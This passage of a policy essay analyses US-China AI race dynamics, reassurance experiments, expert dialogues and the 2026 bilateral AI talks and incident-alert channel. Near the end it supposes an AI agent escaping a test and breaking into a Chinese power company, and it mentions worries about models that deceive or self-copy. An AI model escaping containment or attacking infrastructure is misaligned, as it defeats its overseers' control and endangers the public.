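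The model leaves out a lot. It treats each country as a single decision-maker, but American laboratories would still compete with each other if China stopped. It also covers only whether governments race, though they choose how fast to go as well. The model is useful mainly for separating disagreements about what the rival will do from disagreements about how much the winner would gain, which people often confuse.

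### Whether talk of a race creates one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that race rhetoric is dangerous partly because it can help bring about the race it describes. They also warned that a real race could make conflict more likely and lead developers to neglect safety.

In the model, rhetoric can push a country to race by raising its estimate of the probability that its rival will race. If South's estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.4 after reading North's speeches, South will race before North has decided anything. Rhetoric can also make victory seem more valuable. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in Transformer, wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". An American who believes him will expect China to race and think almost anything is better than losing.

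The "missile gap" is an example of a country reacting to a lead that its rival didn't have. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs later showed that the United States was ahead, but it had already expanded its own programme. The Soviet Union built many more missiles in the following decade, though it also had other reasons, including its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis.

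The obvious objection is that the United States and China would be rivals whatever anyone called it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh partly agree, saying the rhetoric also reflects real changes in strategy, with research groups competing for scarce talent and China announcing ambitious national goals. Both countries' armed forces would want AI for a war over Taiwan even if no politician had ever used the word "race". And if racing alone really is worth 5, countries will race even if nobody talks about it.

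The objection is convincing about why the rivalry exists but less convincing about how intense it has to be. Chinese companies would compete with OpenAI for customers anyway, but neither government has to treat a few months' lead as a matter of survival because of that. Still, actions have probably mattered more than words. Washington's decision to cut off chip supplies gave Beijing much better reason to worry about chips than any speech did.

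Researchers could isolate the effect of words by looking for a moment when the language changed and little else did. The publication of the American AI Action Plan in July 2025 is a candidate, because it did not immediately change what American models could do. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument would be much stronger if Chinese planning documents from that summer showed that officials raised their estimate of American ambitions and changed a decision because of it, but outsiders are unlikely to see such documents soon.

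### Which Chinese messages reassure Americans

Even where reassurance could work in principle, it is hard to know what would reassure a worried American. Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, tested this with an experiment they ran in December 2022, more than three years before they published it. The experiment was about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad, so its results apply to AI only by analogy.

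Lin and Ralston surveyed about 1,270 American foreign policy experts (former officials, think-tank researchers and academics) and 1,931 members of the public. Respondents rated the Belt and Road's threat to American interests from 0 to 6. Everyone read that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called concerns about the programme in Africa overstated. Lin and Ralston then randomly gave each person one of three reasons for Wang's view, or no reason.

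| Wang's reason | Main effects on perceived threat |
|---|---|
| China is waiving and restructuring African debts | Down 0.50 among think-tank researchers |
| Everyone can gain, including the United States | Down about 0.53 among Republican experts, security experts and East Asia experts |
| The United States invests in Africa too, so it is only fair to let China do so | Up about 0.23 among policymakers and the public |

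Political scientists call the debt relief a costly signal, because a country with aggressive plans would be less willing to pay for it. It had a clear effect only on think-tank researchers, although this kind of message should reassure people most. None of the three messages reassured policymakers, who were the most worried group to begin with, scoring 0.82 to 1.07 points higher than the others.

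These results are less certain than they look. The 231 think-tank researchers were split four ways, leaving about 58 per group. Assuming a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which is a guess, the drop of 0.50 is about 1.8 standard errors. On the same assumption, the rise of 0.23 is about 2.4 standard errors among the public but less than one among the 255 policymakers. Testing three messages on four samples also gave 12 chances to find an effect, before counting subgroups such as Republicans.

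Because the groups were small, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest reassuring effect on policymakers, so Chinese statements might still reassure them. The policymakers read only one sentence in a survey, whereas in practice officials would see whether China kept its promise.

Lin and Ralston say policymakers may also be right to worry more than other people, but they cite a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman that found national security officials badly overconfident. Statements that participants thought were 90 per cent likely to be true were true only 58 per cent of the time. Such overconfidence can make officials too trusting as well as too fearful. If an official in North is 90 per cent sure that South will hold back, but such judgements are right only 58 per cent of the time, the real chance of a race is 42 per cent, which is above the one-third limit.

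If the findings carry over to AI, Chinese complaints about American double standards on chips may make Americans more suspicious, even if the complaints are fair. Letting foreign testers examine an unreleased Chinese model might reassure Americans more, since it would expose weaknesses and require China to give something up. The United States could make an equivalent gesture by giving Chinese hospitals early warning of software flaws that Mythos finds. Nobody appears to have tested either idea or run a matching experiment on Chinese experts.

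### A fear that both countries share

Some researchers hope to base cooperation on a danger that threatens both countries, so that neither has to trust the other's motives. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Akash Wasil and Tim Durgin compared public statements by officials, scientists and company leaders. They searched for Chinese statements using terms such as "general artificial intelligence", "existential risk" and "alignment", and Durgin translated those that had no English version. On the American side, they concentrated on policymakers and testimony to Congress.

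People in China and the United States have raised similar worries about AI. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default be catastrophic. A Chinese standards committee told companies to watch for models that can deceive people or copy themselves. In the United States, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio warned senators about loss of control, and Representative Don Beyer said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too high to ignore.

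Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they say their search was not systematic, so their results can't show how many experts in either country share these views. Still, they found that people with some standing in both countries have publicly described the same danger, which makes talks about it easier to start.

The two countries differed more on how to cooperate. China's Global AI Governance Initiative called for countries to share AI knowledge and release technology on open-source terms, with no country left behind. A bill in the US Senate proposed that American officials set standards with "like-minded countries". A Chinese reader who fears exclusion could see the bill as a plan to write the rules without China.

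A shared fear of accidents could still change the outcome. If each country that races creates a risk that lowers both countries' original payoffs by one point, racing alone is worth 2, a two-way race is worth 0 and holding back alone is worth −1. Holding back is then the better choice whenever *q* is below two thirds, so even North would hold back.

Persuading both governments that racing is dangerous might discourage them from racing even if they believe in a decisive advantage, which promises of good behaviour can't do. If racing alone is worth 5 points before accounting for accidents, and the accident risk from each country that races takes two points from both, holding back is best unless the other country is certain to race.

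The danger of AI will discourage racing only if people believe that racing itself causes it. An American who thinks only Chinese laboratories are careless will conclude that the United States should build the technology first. A Chinese official who thinks American warnings are a trick to slow China down won't count the danger against racing at all.

### Unofficial talks between experts

Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between experts from two countries, often held with their governments' knowledge. The best known on this subject are the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Signatories of their statements include Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing Academy of AI.

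In 2023 the participants asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The participants also wanted governments to agree on "clear red lines" and to require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, according to Wasil and Durgin. Before releasing the most advanced models, developers would have to convince regulators that the models would not cross those lines.

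The Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists began meeting in 1957, are a hopeful precedent. Participants later credited those conversations with helping to prepare the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Scientists could discuss an idea there for years before either government had to take a position on it.

The AI dialogues may be having a similar effect, but the evidence is thin. American officials now want to exchange ideas with China on testing models before release, which the scientists were recommending three years earlier. But testing a dangerous product before selling it is a fairly obvious idea, and officials may have thought of it themselves. Abiri (2026), in the Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

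A joint statement is weak evidence that a meeting changed anyone's mind. If the people who accept invitations put the chance of a race at 0.2 and those who refuse put it at 0.6, the meeting will end in friendly agreement without changing either group's estimate. Researchers at important Chinese companies now need permission to travel, so Beijing can also affect who attends. The people whose fear matters most, such as military planners, are probably the least likely to come.

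### The official talks of 2026

Officials can make commitments that scientists can't. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session of the US-China AI dialogue in New York on 20 September. They held it within the existing trade talks, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted a shared understanding of the main risks, including AI agents escaping control and non-state groups launching attacks.

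Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents but kept chip export controls out of the discussion. That probably made agreement easier, but it also meant that the session left out one of Chinese developers' main fears, losing access to computing power.

By 26 September both governments had confirmed they would set up the incident channel, according to CBS News. The White House also announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next meeting due by November. Two days later, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). But Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to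 report or what a government would have to disclose (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might at first think an attack and an accident equally likely. Suppose they expect Washington to call and explain in 90 per cent of accidents, and to make the same call falsely in 30 per cent of attacks. A call would lower their estimate of the chance of an attack from 50 to 25 per cent.

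Silence would raise it to about 88 per cent. Once a channel exists, failing to use it becomes alarming, even if the real reason is that the company hasn't told its own government yet. The channel is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

Bessent said on 10 November that the meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The main result announced so far is the presidents' agreement on military AI, and the source for it is Bessent's account in the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

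*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) is the account from Xinhua, China's state news agency. It reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, but it doesn't mention any agreement about military operations. Xi may have accepted the principle without wanting to publicise it, or Bessent may have made a general remark sound more specific. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

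Neither the Reuters report nor Xinhua's mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue in Shenzhen, so it is unclear whether officials held the round they had promised for November. The two presidents did talk about AI, but their conversation can't replace specialists working out what counts as an incident and whom to call.

Restrictions continued alongside the talks. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected Washington's November chip rules to test the improvement in relations. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, suggested starting with easier subjects such as farm trade, where early results could build trust (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). His advice is sensible, but trust built through farm trade may not extend to AI, which some Americans think could decide who runs the world.

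### How to tell whether contact reduces fear

Contact and low fear often go together without one causing the other. Living in the United States may have reduced distrust among the China-educated researchers in the 2019 survey, or people who already liked the country may have been more willing to move there. Contact can also cause resentment, as Yao Shunyu's departure from Anthropic showed.

Organisers of Track II dialogues could test whether their meetings reduce fear. If they had 80 suitable applicants for 40 places, they could choose who attends by lot and ask all 80, before the meeting and a year later, how likely they thought the other country was to take particular hostile steps. If those estimates fell more among the people who attended, that would be good evidence that the meeting had reduced their fear. The answers would have to be anonymous, because Chinese researchers, and American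 think-tank experts under pressure to sound tough, might not answer frankly under their own names.

Reducing fear helps only if the fear was exaggerated. Meetings that lowered Americans' estimate of the probability that China is racing to develop AI from 60% to 20% would be harmful if China was racing. A better test of such meetings is whether attendees make more accurate predictions, for example about whether the other government will report an incident or restrict a new technology within six months.

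A record of how the official channel had been used would help each side judge whether to trust it. Suppose that over two years journalists and companies revealed ten serious incidents affecting the other country. If the responsible government had already reported eight of them through the channel, officials on the other side would have reason to trust it, but if only one had been reported, they would have learned to ignore it.

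Friendlier opinion polls would be much weaker evidence of the talks' effect. American views of China had been improving since 2023, long before the September session, so a further improvement in 2027 wouldn't show that the talks had caused it. It would be more persuasive if a government accepted a disadvantage, such as delaying a model, because of a warning from the other side.

The presidents' meeting in Miami in mid-December will be an early, modest test. If both governments then publish the same definition of an AI incident, their officials have probably done some real work together. If only Washington describes what they agreed, Chinese and American officials could still disagree about when to call each other.
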